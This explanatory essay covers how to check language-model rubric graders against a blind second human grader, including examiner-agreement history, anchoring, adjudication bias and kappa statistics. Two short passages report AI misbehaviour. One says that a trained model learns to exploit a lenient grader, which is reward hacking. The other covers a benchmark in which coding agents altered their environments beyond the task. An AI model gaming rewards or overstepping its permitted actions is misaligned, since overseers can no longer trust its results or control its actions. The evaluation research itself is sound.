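# Judging automated graders against a second human grader when there is no answer key

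## Grading with a rubric when no answer key exists

A rubric is a marking scheme that splits the judgement of an answer into separate criteria, called rubric items. Teachers and examination boards use rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers use them to mark text written by language models. A binary item is either met or not met, while a partial-credit item has several ordered levels, such as 0 to 3 points. Either a person or a program can apply the rubric. The program is now usually a language model that receives the answer and the rubric together. When there is no answer key to compare the program's marks with, evaluators usually have two people grade the same answers separately, then check whether the program agrees with one of them about as well as the other person does.

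### One answer, three graders

Suppose a school sets the question "Should the council close Market Street to cars?" and a pupil writes:

> The council should close Market Street. When the next town closed its main street, shop takings rose by a tenth in a year. Some shopkeepers worry about deliveries, but they will get used to it.

Two people and a program mark the answer on three rubric items.

| Rubric item | First grader | Second grader | Automated grader |
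|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position (binary) | met | met | met |
| Answers an objection (binary) | not met | met | met |
| Supports the position with evidence (0–3) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first grader's marks serve as the initial reference for judging the program. The second grader is another qualified person, who marks the same answer without seeing anyone else's marks. Human–human agreement is how closely these two people's marks match, and here they match on one item out of three. Machine–human agreement is how closely the program's marks match one person's, and here the program matches each person on two items. Three items are far too few to support a conclusion. Published comparisons use hundreds of items and often report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected from guessing.

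If each binary item is worth one point, both human graders give the pupil 3 out of 5. Their totals match exactly, although they differ on most of the rubric. This is a good reason to compare marks item by item, as *BLUEX v2* (2026) does for open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. In that study, two reviewers and a language model each marked the same answers on each criterion.

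The dispute over the objection is typical. The pupil mentions deliveries but dismisses the problem without giving a reason. The first grader takes "answers an objection" to require a reason, while the second accepts any reply. Neither has misread the pupil. The item's wording allows both interpretations, so only the graders' own judgement can settle the case.

### Tasks with and without a key

Some tasks come with their own check, such as a sum with a numerical answer or software that either passes or fails its tests. Such a check is a gold standard, meaning a reference known to be correct independently of the kind of judgement being examined. Anyone can compare a mark against it. Answer keys can contain mistakes and software tests can miss bugs, but a person can show the mistake by running the program, without polling graders.

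An essay has no answer key, and neither does a written proof with gaps in it. Even if the theorem and every line of the proof are true, the grader must still decide whether a missing step is one that any competent reader would fill in or the one the problem was meant to test. A grader can look up the figures in a research report, but whether its author chose the important findings is a matter of opinion. A single rubric will often contain some items that have a key and some that don't, so it is more exact to say that an item has or lacks a key than to say it of a whole task.

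According to *Marking consistency metrics*, from Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, a candidate's probability of receiving the official "definitive" grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. Ofqual accepts that more than one mark may be legitimate for some responses, so not all of the shortfall in English is error. Counting those marks as correct would raise the probabilities somewhat.

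Taking the consensus of several experts helps, but the consensus is still a judgement and can be wrong. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described two surveys. He asked 96 people to guess his weight, and their average, 10 stone 11 pounds, was exactly right. He also asked how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a gold coin. The median of the 80 answers was about 50, and one person said 20,000. The true figure was 6. The wide scatter of these answers would have warned a careful reader that people were unsure, but it took a pair of scales to show that nearly all of them had guessed too high.

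No instrument measures the quality of an essay. Averaging several experts' scores cancels out their individual errors, but not the errors most of them share. Researchers still tend to describe the average as more than expert opinion. *iRULER* (2026), a study of AI feedback on writing, tested language-model graders against the averaged scores of two expert English tutors and called those scores the "ground truth", though both tutors had read only 24 of the 96 essays in the sample. The average may well be the best reference available, but it is still the opinion of two people.

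### Agreement, reliability, accuracy and validity

Writers on grading use these four words loosely, and much confusion about automated graders comes from sliding between them.

Two graders agree when their marks match, even if both marks are wrong. For example, a proof might state that *a* equals *b* and, several lines later, divide both sides of an equation by *a* − *b*. Two graders in a hurry could both miss this division by zero and mark the item "every step is valid" as met.

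Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between answers and not grader error. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, give the equivalent definition for tests, as a proportion of variance:

reliability = variance from real differences ÷ (variance from real differences + variance from error)

If real differences contribute a variance of 9 and grader error a variance of 1, reliability is 0.9. If the same graders mark answers much closer in quality, with a real variance of 1, reliability falls to 0.5 even though grader error hasn't changed. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the particular set of answers that was marked. Reliability also doesn't measure severity. A grader who always takes one point off every essay makes all the marks too low, but the variation between essays stays the same, and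 so does reliability.

Accuracy is the share of marks that are correct, and measuring it directly requires a gold standard. The word is often used without one. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics automatically, compared language-model graders with human experts on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion. It described the aim as measuring "grading accuracy", but the comparison measures agreement between the models and the experts. The paper also ran one model eight times and found that its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria. This is evidence that the model grades consistently, but a model that misapplied a criterion the same way in all eight runs would score just as high.

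Marks are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) recounts research by Elizabeth Kahn on fifteen English teachers who shared a rubric and regularly swapped papers to show that their marking was reliable and unbiased. Kahn objected that the rubric rewarded pupils more for producing a rigid five-paragraph essay than for the quality or persuasiveness of their ideas. Graders could apply such a rubric perfectly and still fail to identify the best writers. Double grading would not reveal the problem, because every grader would be using the same rubric.

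### Examiners and chance

Edgeworth took up the problem of telling a severe grader from an erratic one in "The Statistics of Examinations" (1888) and "The Element of Chance in Competitive Examinations" (1890), and set out the mathematics in the paper that contains the guessing surveys. His best data were 400 English compositions that two examiners had each marked. He squared the difference between each composition's two marks, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gave 67 marks, or about 30% of the average mark of 227. The two sets of marks also differed by a constant of about 20, which Edgeworth removed because a constant difference does not change the order of the candidates. The figure fell only to 64, so most of the disagreement was about which compositions were better. Individual examiners could also be inconsistent. When a Mrs Bryant of the North London Collegiate School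 re-marked forty geometry papers after some weeks, her two sets of marks differed by 12%.

Edgeworth wanted to know how much a candidate's result depended on the choice of examiner. He defined the ideal mark as the average that an indefinite number of equally competent examiners would give, which later writers call the true score. In one civil service examination, 171 candidates competed for 50 clerkships. He calculated that a different set of equally competent examiners would most probably have displaced 7 of the 50 winners. Only about a third of the winners had odds of 100 to 1 or better against losing their place. This estimate was cautious because he assumed the smallest disagreement between examiners that he had seen in any subject. Each candidate also sat about ten papers, so errors had a chance to cancel out, which they can't do when there is only a single mark on a single rubric item.

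In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott made the same point about English papers. They sent copies of two pupils' papers to 200 high schools and analysed the marks out of 100 that 142 teachers returned. Brimi gives the spread as 37 points on one paper and 44 on the other, while Starch's later summary gives marks from 64 to 98 and from 50 to 98. The pupil's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it. Starch and Elliott expected teachers to agree more closely on mathematics, but when more than a hundred marked the same geometry paper, the marks ran from 28 to 92. Meadows and Billington report that this was partly because some teachers took marks off for an untidy script and others did not.

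A range depends on the two most extreme teachers and tends to widen as more teachers take part, so it exaggerates the gap that a typical pair would show. The teachers also worked in different schools with no common rubric. Starch addressed this in 1913 by having ten instructors from one university department mark the same ten papers, and they disagreed almost as much. One instructor averaged 13 points below the group and marked every paper below the group's average. When Starch adjusted all ten instructors to a common level of severity, the average deviation fell only from 5.3 points to 4.3, and he concluded that differences in severity accounted for little of the disagreement. This seems to understate their effect, because independent sources of error add as squares. Comparing the squares of the two figures attributes roughly a third of the disagreement to severity.

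Whether training makes graders agree depends on what they are trained to do. A June 1922 letter to the editor of *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* reported high reliability in at least one subject from an examinations board whose readers had common instructions and had worked side by side for days under supervisors who wanted uniformity. Brimi found less agreement when repeating the 1912 experiment with teachers from one school district, all of whom had attended at least two days of training in a common method of judging writing. The 73 who marked a pupil's essay out of 100 gave it scores from 50 to 96, with a standard deviation of 9.6, which implies a typical gap of about 13 points between two teachers picked at random. The essay argued against abortion, and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views may have affected their marks. Each teacher also drew up their own point scheme from the common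 list of traits, so they hardly shared a rubric with fixed items and fixed points.

### Language models as graders

Schools also avoided inconsistent scoring by moving from open questions to multiple-choice exams, on which any two scorers reach essentially the same result. In a letter about AI marking, a reader of Princeton Alumni Weekly recalled that the instability of human scoring was one of the reasons for the move. Language models weaken the case for avoiding open questions, because they can apply a rubric to free text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes, in a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, that they do so more cheaply and quickly than people. Open-ended answers are now practical to mark in bulk, which revives the old doubt about whether their marks are reliable.

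Grading errors also matter more now that the marks are used to train other AI systems. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method in which a language model checks another model's work against rubric items and the marks serve as the reward. If the grader is lenient on some item, the other model will tend to learn to exploit that leniency over many rounds of training.

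The evidence for checking one automated grader against another is poor. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) collected 105,600 evaluations by three leading language models of answers from 32 others. The three ranked the 32 almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99), but the average correlation between their scores on individual answers was only 0.72. The paper attributes much of the consensus to surface features that all three rely on, and finds that sharing only the structure of a rubric restores 62% of the total agreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clarifying the rubric's wording would help. This increased the language models' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people.

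Evaluators still need human marks to check an automated grader, and its rate of agreement with a human is hard to interpret without knowing how often two humans agree with each other. The grader in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* agreed with human annotation on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. If two careful people would agree on 90% of those items, the program is doing about as well as a colleague would, but if they would agree on 99%, it is making many mistakes that a colleague would not.

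## What makes a second grading independent

A second grader's marks are a fair standard for judging the program only if nothing pushed that grader towards agreeing with the first. The evaluator must hide the first grader's marks and the program's from the second grader, along with any comments that came with them. Both graders need the same answer and the same rubric, or their marks may differ only because they were looking at different things. They also must not have agreed beforehand on how to mark these particular answers. Examiners call this blind double marking. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) notes that on-screen marking lets two examiners work on the same script (a candidate's written paper) at the same time, so neither has to use a copy the other has written on.

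Independent graders' marks still tend to rise and fall together, because both graders respond to the quality of the answer. They can also miss the same error, such as a division by zero. Blind grading prevents only the agreement that comes from one grader copying the other, deliberately or not.

The program must also be developed without the marks that will be used to test it. In the Google Research study *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), experts and a language model both graded creative tasks by 280 students. The researchers used 100 of the submissions to improve the model's instructions and the experts' rubric, then measured agreement on the other 180. If they had measured agreement on all 280, part of it would have come from fitting the instructions to marks they already had.

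### Shared training and shared marks

Two graders can train together and still be independent. They can mark practice answers, discuss them and work out what the rubric means, because a qualified grader is supposed to know how to read the rubric. In another part of the same Google study, two raters did several rounds of this before scoring conversations for skills such as conflict resolution. Even after this training, their agreement was only moderate, with Cohen's kappa between 0.45 and 0.64.

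An automated grader can look better than it is if the second human grader is untrained. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) had 28 people grade beginners' Java programs with a common rubric, in seven groups of four, with everyone in a group grading the same 40 programs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for more than two graders, and took 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The groups averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for readability. A mediocre automated grader would compare well with human graders like these, so the second grader should have the same training as the people who normally do the grading.

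Graders can train together, but the answers they practice on should not be reused to test their agreement. Suppose the two graders of the Market Street essay discuss it and decide that answering an objection requires giving a reason. They can apply that decision to every other essay, but their new marks for this one are no longer independent. If they rewrite the rubric after the discussion, they should measure agreement only on answers that both grade after the rewrite.

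### What visible marks do to the second grader

Examination boards have long had to decide whether to "clean" a script, by removing the first examiner's marks and comments, before a second examiner sees it. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of the same 200 scripts, 100 clean and 100 with the original marks and comments. According to Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), the new marks differed from the original ones by an average of 5.51 on the clean scripts and 2.74 on the annotated ones, and the correlations with the original marks were 0.87 and 0.94 respectively. However, the two batches contained different scripts, so the clean ones may have been harder to mark.

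*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007) removed this doubt by having every script re-marked both clean, with the original marks hidden, and annotated, with them showing. The study used 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. In each subject, two senior examiners each re-marked 100 clean scripts and 100 annotated ones, and one examiner's clean scripts were the other's annotated ones. On the Greek paper, which was out of 60, they gave exactly the original mark to 17% of the clean scripts and 50% of the annotated ones. The average difference from the original mark was 1.97 marks for clean scripts and 0.67 for annotated ones. A version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was 0.81 for clean scripts and 0.93 for annotated ones.

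The English results show where some of the extra agreement came from. When the two senior examiners could not see the original marks, they gave an average of 3.2 marks out of 40 more than the original examiners. When they could see the original marks, they gave only 0.7 more. The most natural explanation is anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number they have already seen. *Examiners annotations practice and purpose* cites Laming's psychological account, in which examiners rely on whatever else is in front of them, including a colleague's notes, where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain.

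Vidal Rodeiro also suggests, more favourably, that the comments may show the second examiner a good point they would have missed, so that the two agree for a sound reason. But the first examiner's oversights can carry over in the same way, because nothing on the page marks them. For measuring agreement, it doesn't matter which explanation is right, because the second mark contains some of the first examiner's judgement either way.

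One way to test whether a second mark adds anything new is to average it with the first and see whether the error shrinks, because copied or shared errors do not cancel out. In *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, Fearnley (2005) used the same 100 scripts per subject throughout and compared examiners' marks with those of a senior examiner who had marked clean copies. When the examiners also marked clean copies, averaging the marks of random pairs reduced the typical gap from the senior examiner's marks from 3.9 to 3.1 out of 54 in English, and from 5.2 to 4.5 out of 55 in business studies. When the second examiner in each pair could see the first one's marks, averaging reduced the gap only from 3.8 to 3.4 in English and left it at 6.3 in business studies.

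The comparison is imperfect because different people marked the clean and annotated copies. Fearnley had also tried to match severe examiners with lenient ones in the annotated pairs, rather than pairing them at random. Re-pairing the clean-copy examiners in a similar way still gave a gain of about 0.6 marks in both subjects, so the pairing method probably doesn't explain the difference.

Experience may not protect people from anchoring. Two severe assistant examiners in English gave average marks of 32.4 and 32.5. A senior examiner who could see their marks averaged 33.6, while another who worked from clean copies averaged 35.1. Only one senior examiner worked each way, so the first may just have been stricter. Even so, routine checks in which a senior examiner can see the earlier marks deserve some suspicion. *A review of literature on item level marker agreement* describes two studies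 of such checks, one covering 38 subjects, that found correlations generally above 0.95. Both sets of researchers acknowledged that the visible marks might have raised the correlations.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the original marks visible when the aim is to give a candidate the most accurate mark. In 2015 Ofqual had 32 senior examiners re-mark scripts in several ways and estimated each script's true score by averaging the marks that examiners gave to clean copies. Examiners who reviewed the original marking came closer to this estimate than those who marked a clean copy alone, even though the clean-copy marks were part of the average. This is probably because a reviewed mark draws on two people's readings of the script. Pairs of examiners who marked clean copies separately and then discussed their differences did best. Their final marks were within two marks of the estimate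 on 86% of scripts, compared with 74% for the original marks.

Discussion can therefore improve the marks, but it has to come after both graders have recorded their own, because only those first marks can measure how well the graders agree. Showing the second grader the earlier marks would not save much time. Vidal Rodeiro's examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not the scripts were annotated, although some had expected the annotated ones to go faster.

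### Choosing the answers and the graders

Evaluators rarely have the money to double-grade everything, so the answers they pick affect the result. A random sample is the safest choice because its agreement rate estimates the rate for the whole collection. Evaluators can easily depart from randomness without meaning to. Fearnley avoided scripts that would not photocopy well, which probably removed some of the untidiest. All the scripts in Ofqual's 2015 experiment came from candidates who had asked for a review, and most such candidates are just below a grade boundary. That sample suits a study of reviews, but the results may not hold for ordinary scripts.

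The program's rate of agreement with a human grader and the rate of agreement between two human graders should come from the same answers. Evaluators are often tempted to send the second grader only the answers on which the program's confidence seemed low. Those answers are likely to be hard for people too, so the human–human rate will look low, and the program will look good by comparison if its own rate comes from the full range of answers. In the Google study, about half of the 373 conversations had one expert rating and about a quarter had two, so the program and two experts can be compared directly only on that quarter.

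Over-sampling hard answers is fine if the evaluator weights the results afterwards. Suppose two human graders would agree on 95% of the 900 routine answers in a set of 1,000, and on 60% of the 100 borderline ones. Double-grading 100 of each gives a raw agreement rate of 77.5%. Weighting the groups by their real sizes gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%, the rate expected from a random sample.

Graders should also not know which answers someone else is also grading, in case they take more care over those. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes how examination boards slip "seed" scripts, which senior examiners have already marked, into each examiner's allocation at random intervals. The examiner marks them without knowing they are seeds. An evaluator can mix double-graded answers in with the rest in the same way.

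The simplest arrangement uses the same two people throughout, as the Google study did, but the agreement rate then describes only those two. Fearnley's English examiners all marked the same 100 scripts, yet their average marks ranged from 32.4 to 40.6. Two people from the same end of that range would agree far more closely than two from opposite ends. Drawing pairs at random from a larger pool gives a better estimate of how closely any two qualified graders would agree, although each pair then shares fewer answers and it is harder to tell which graders are severe. Matching examiners by their record instead of pairing them at random seems to add little. Fearnley found no benefit from it, and Ofqual's 2014 review reports that Wood and Quinn found almost none in 1976.

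The person who wrote the rubric can be one of the graders if the evaluator wants to find out whether the rubric is clear. The writer of the Market Street rubric knows whether answering an objection was supposed to require a reason, while everyone else has only the rubric's wording. If the writer is the first grader, a disagreement with the second may come from an unclear rubric rather than from an answer that is hard to judge. An evaluator who wants to estimate how well two ordinary users of the rubric agree should use two graders who did not write it.

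People who built the automated grader are also less independent as second graders, because they know how it tends to mark and would like it to do well. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, tested a program that grades students' data-analysis notebooks against two instructors, neither of whom saw the other's scores. Both instructors had also helped create the system, which the paper lists as a limitation. Hiding the scores prevented copying but could not remove the knowledge and interest they shared as its designers.

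Having one person grade the same answer twice is a useful extra check, but it cannot replace a second grader because it shows only how consistent that person is, as with Mrs Bryant's geometry papers. The main obstacle is that the person may remember grading the answer before. Messer and colleagues hid a duplicate of one program in the second batch of 20. Only one of the 22 participants who didn't notice the duplicate gave it the same grades as before on all four criteria. Graders this inconsistent would often disagree with a second grader even if both understood the rubric the same way.

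### Reviewing only the disagreements

Even when everyone has graded blind, the evaluator can undo the independence afterwards. Evaluators commonly compare the person's marks with the program's, recheck the items on which the two differ, and correct the person's marks where they seem wrong. This adjudication is one-sided because nobody rechecks the items on which the two agreed.

No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a 2026 service for practice exams in English, has teachers mark a sample of answers without seeing the AI's marks. If a teacher's mark and the AI's are far apart, the system flags the script for a senior marker, who can overrule the AI. The service also uses the teachers' marks to adjust the AI's scale. This is a sensible way to catch bad marks and may well make pupils' marks more accurate, but agreement between the adjusted AI marks and those same teachers' marks would be a poor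 test of the AI.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) used one-sided adjudication to check an automated grader. Its benchmark asks language models for code that cannot exist, such as code that uses a software package nobody has published. A language model then judges whether each response was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. One author labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every response on which the two disagreed. After this review, the labels matched the judge's verdicts on 94% of responses, with a kappa of 0.91. The paper reports no figure from before the review, so we cannot tell how much of the agreement came from the review.

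There are some reasons to trust the result. Eight disagreements survived, so the author did not always defer to the judge. Many of the cases also turned on a fact that anyone can look up, such as whether a package exists, which leaves less room for deference than grading an essay would. The researchers also labelled 30 responses blind for a different label, which recorded how a hallucination showed up in the code, and matched the judge on 29.

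The possible size of the distortion is easy to work out. Suppose a person and a program each mark 1,000 binary items, and each independently gets 100 wrong. Both should be wrong on about 10 items, and their marks on those items agree because a binary item has only one wrong mark. Before any review, they therefore agree on 820 items, or 82%. The person then reviews the 180 disagreements and corrects all 90 of their own errors, but wrongly defers to the program on 45 of the 90 items where only the program was wrong.

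| First marks | Items | Reviewed? | Agreements after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | no | 810 |
| Only the person wrong | 90 | yes | 90 |
| Only the program wrong | 90 | yes | 45 |
| Both wrong | 10 | no | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **955** |

Measured agreement is now 95.5%, although the program is still right only 90% of the time. The review raised the accuracy of the person's marks from 90% to 94.5%, but it made them a worse test of the program, because the program also made every error that remains in them.

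The remedy is to have a third person grade the disputed items without seeing either mark, and to use the mark that two of the three graders gave as the reference. This person will make mistakes too, but has no reason to favour the program. In the example, if they are equally likely to err on both kinds of disputed item, their mistakes cancel out and the program agrees with the reference on 91% of items. The mistakes cancel exactly only if the first person and the program are equally accurate. The figure is still one point too high because the first person and the program both got 10 items wrong, so the third grader's batch should include a random sample of the items they agreed on. Mixing these in also keeps the third grader from knowing which items are disputed.

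The evaluator should publish the 82% agreement from the original blind marks, whatever the review finds. A second person as accurate as the first, making independent errors, would also agree with the first on 82% of items. Comparing the reviewed 95.5% with that person's 82% would make the program look much better than the second person when it is exactly as good.

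## Agreement on pass/fail rubric items

Two graders who agree on 90% of their pass/fail marks may both be reading the answers carefully, or they may both be passing almost everything. To tell which, an evaluator needs four counts: the answers both graders passed, those both failed, those only the first passed, and those only the second passed. Suppose two graders mark 100 essays on the item "answers an objection", and about half of the essays fail.

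| Balanced class | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| First grader fails | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The same two graders then mark 100 essays from a stronger class and pass nearly all of them.

| Skewed class | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 88 | 5 | 93 |
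| First grader fails | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of essays on which the two marks match. It is (45 + 45) ÷ 100 in the balanced class and (88 + 2) ÷ 100 in the skewed class, or 90% in both.

### Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to remove the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

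The expected agreement is calculated from the graders' pass rates. In the balanced class, each grader passes half the essays. If they assigned those marks at random, they would both pass 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the essays and both fail another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe the top of the fraction as the agreement beyond chance and the bottom as the agreement beyond chance that perfectly agreeing graders would achieve. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

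In the skewed class each grader passes 93% of the essays. Random marks at that rate would agree on 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.8698 of them. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 ÷ 0.1302 = 0.23.

Scott's pi (William Scott, 1955) uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates. When the graders have equal pass rates, as here, pi equals kappa. When two graders have marked every item pass or fail, Krippendorff's alpha is pi with a small-sample correction, and it comes to 0.24 in the skewed class. Fleiss' kappa, which researchers use for larger groups of graders, also equals Scott's pi when there are only two, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

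Kappa and pi differ when one grader is more lenient. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two tables in which the raters both say yes to 40 cases out of 100 and both say no to 20. If the 40 disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.17. If 35 go one way and 5 the other, one rater says yes to 75 cases and the other to 45, and kappa rises to 0.24. The raters agree on as many cases as before, but the agreement expected by chance falls as their rates of saying yes move apart. Pi is 0.17 for both tables. This is a reason to prefer pi for testing automated graders, because a program shouldn't score better for being more lenient than the person it is compared with.

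### Alternatives to kappa

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted kappa in 1993. It is the kappa the graders would have had if they had agreed just as often but split their marks evenly between passes and fails. Expected agreement is then always 50%, so the formula reduces to 2 × raw agreement − 1, which gives 0.80 for both classes. The adjusted kappa therefore adds no information to the raw agreement rate.

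The statistician Kilem Gwet kept the form of Cohen's formula but changed the model of chance agreement. In Gwet's model, graders are sure of some marks and guess the others, and a guess produces agreement half the time. The estimated share of guesses is 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average pass rate, so it is higher when passes and fails are more evenly mixed. Half of that share, 2*q*(1 − *q*), is the expected agreement. In the skewed class it is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.1302, and Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is (0.90 − 0.1302) ÷ (1 − 0.1302) = 0.89. When the graders' pass rates are equal, AC1's expected agreement equals kappa's expected disagreement, which is why the two coefficients differ so much here.

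It is also possible to measure agreement on passes and fails separately:

agreement on fails = 2 × both fail ÷ (first grader's fails + second grader's fails)

In the skewed class this is 4 ÷ 14 = 0.29. If we pick one of the two graders' 14 fails at random, there is a 29% chance that the other grader also failed that essay. The same calculation for passes gives 176 ÷ 186 = 0.95.

| Statistic | Balanced class | Skewed class |
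|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Scott's pi | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on passes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on fails | 0.90 | 0.29 |

### The kappa paradox

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described high raw agreement with low kappa as a paradox. They proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. Gwet instead attributed the paradox to the way kappa calculates chance agreement, and some researchers now want to replace kappa altogether. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) conclude that using AC1 would always be appropriate.

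The critics can point out that the same graders could produce both of the tables above. Suppose each grader gives the right mark to 95% of good essays and 95% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the essays deserve to fail, the expected counts round to 45, 45, 5 and 5. If only 2 in 100 deserve to fail, they round to 88, 2, 5 and 5. Kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.23 even though the graders are equally accurate in both cases, so a kappa of 0.23 does not prove that they are inaccurate.

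Defenders of kappa and alpha reply that a sample with few fails gives little evidence that graders can tell fails from passes. The skewed table also supports this view, because a much worse pair of graders could have produced it. Suppose 10 essays in 100 deserve to fail, and each grader catches only 45% of them while wrongly failing 3% of the good essays. The expected counts again round to 88, 2, 5 and 5, so nobody could tell these graders from the careful pair by looking at the table. Even two people who each failed seven of the 100 essays at random would agree on two or more fails about 7% of the time.

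Neither model of chance is realistic. Kappa calculates expected agreement as if graders gave every mark at random, even the passes that both gave for good reasons. AC1 assumes that guesses are like coin flips. In the skewed class, this implies that the graders guessed on 26 essays and disagreed on 13 of them, but they disagreed on only 10. This discrepancy has little effect on the coefficient. A bigger problem is that a grader who knows most essays pass will probably pass an essay when unsure. Two such graders will usually agree without judging the essay, and AC1 counts most of that agreement as genuine.

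The most telling test for automated grading is a program that passes every essay without reading it. In the skewed class, this program would match the first grader on 93 essays.

| Compared with the first grader | Second grader | Program that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.00 |
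| Agreement on fails | 0.29 | 0.00 |

An evaluator who relied on AC1 would prefer this useless program to a human colleague, even though the colleague scores higher on both kappa and agreement on fails.

AC1 also barely changes when the graders stop agreeing on fails. If the ten disagreements remain but the number of essays that both graders fail drops from 5 to 2 to 0, kappa falls from 0.44 to 0.23 to −0.05, while AC1 rises slightly from 0.88 to 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala, whose examples include the first and last of these tables, consider this stability an advantage of AC1. They recommend a similar coefficient that Bangdiwala devised, the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when most cases fall in one category. But such a coefficient adds little to raw agreement, which is almost entirely agreement on passes when fails are rare.

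I therefore agree with kappa's defenders about what a low value means, provided it isn't treated as a measure of skill. A kappa of 0.23 in the skewed class means that these essays provide weak evidence that the graders recognise the same fails. Better evidence requires grading more essays that might fail, because a different coefficient would still be calculated from the same essays.

### Rare categories in recent studies

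Researchers who study language models often run into this problem, because the faults they look for tend to be uncommon. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts rated what a language model had extracted from Italian court judgments. The experts scored the form of its summaries from 1 to 5 and gave identical scores for 78.6% of 28 legal issues, yet kappa was −0.11. The average scores imply that every score was a 4 or a 5, so the scale was in effect binary and the weights used to calculate kappa made no difference. One expert gave four 4s and the other gave two, but they never gave a 4 to the same summary.

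The experts gave so few 4s that, even if they had assigned them at random, they would most likely not have given one to the same summary. The negative kappa therefore doesn't show that they had opposite standards. Piccioli and colleagues call the result a textbook case of the paradox. The same experts had a weighted kappa of 0.91 on a task where the scores were well spread out, which supports this reading. The experts clearly agreed that the summaries were well written, but their scores provide no evidence that they would agree on which ones were weaker.

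The paradox is a less convincing explanation for low kappas in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents, which edit and run software for a user, do things they shouldn't. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority label with the verdicts of three language models. On whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 98% of runs, but kappa was −0.01. The researchers attributed such low kappas largely to the rarity of violations.

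Only one set of counts fits the three models' agreement rates and kappas. The human majority flagged one run out of 200, and none of the models flagged it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged three runs that the majority had cleared, and Gemini-3-Flash flagged 14. Sonnet's 98% agreement therefore shows that it raised few false alarms, but one violation is far too few to test whether a model can catch violations. Gemini-3-Flash's false alarms also matter, because the benchmark used its verdicts to find that agents compromised their environment in up to 53% of runs.

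Kappa was more informative on another question in the same study, whether the agent had read the files it needed and no others. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human majority on 96.5% of runs, with a kappa of 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 85%, with a kappa of 0.08. Both models graded the same runs and were compared with the same human labels, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the gap in kappa. About one run in seven had the less common label, so a program that always gave the more common one would have agreed with the human majority about as often as Sonnet did.

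In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reach the same verdict on a chatbot's response after it has been translated. They attribute cases of high raw agreement but low alpha to the prevalence of one label. On whether the chatbot had refused to give advice, three models each gave matching verdicts about 99.9% of the time, but two had an alpha of 0.00 and the third had 0.86.

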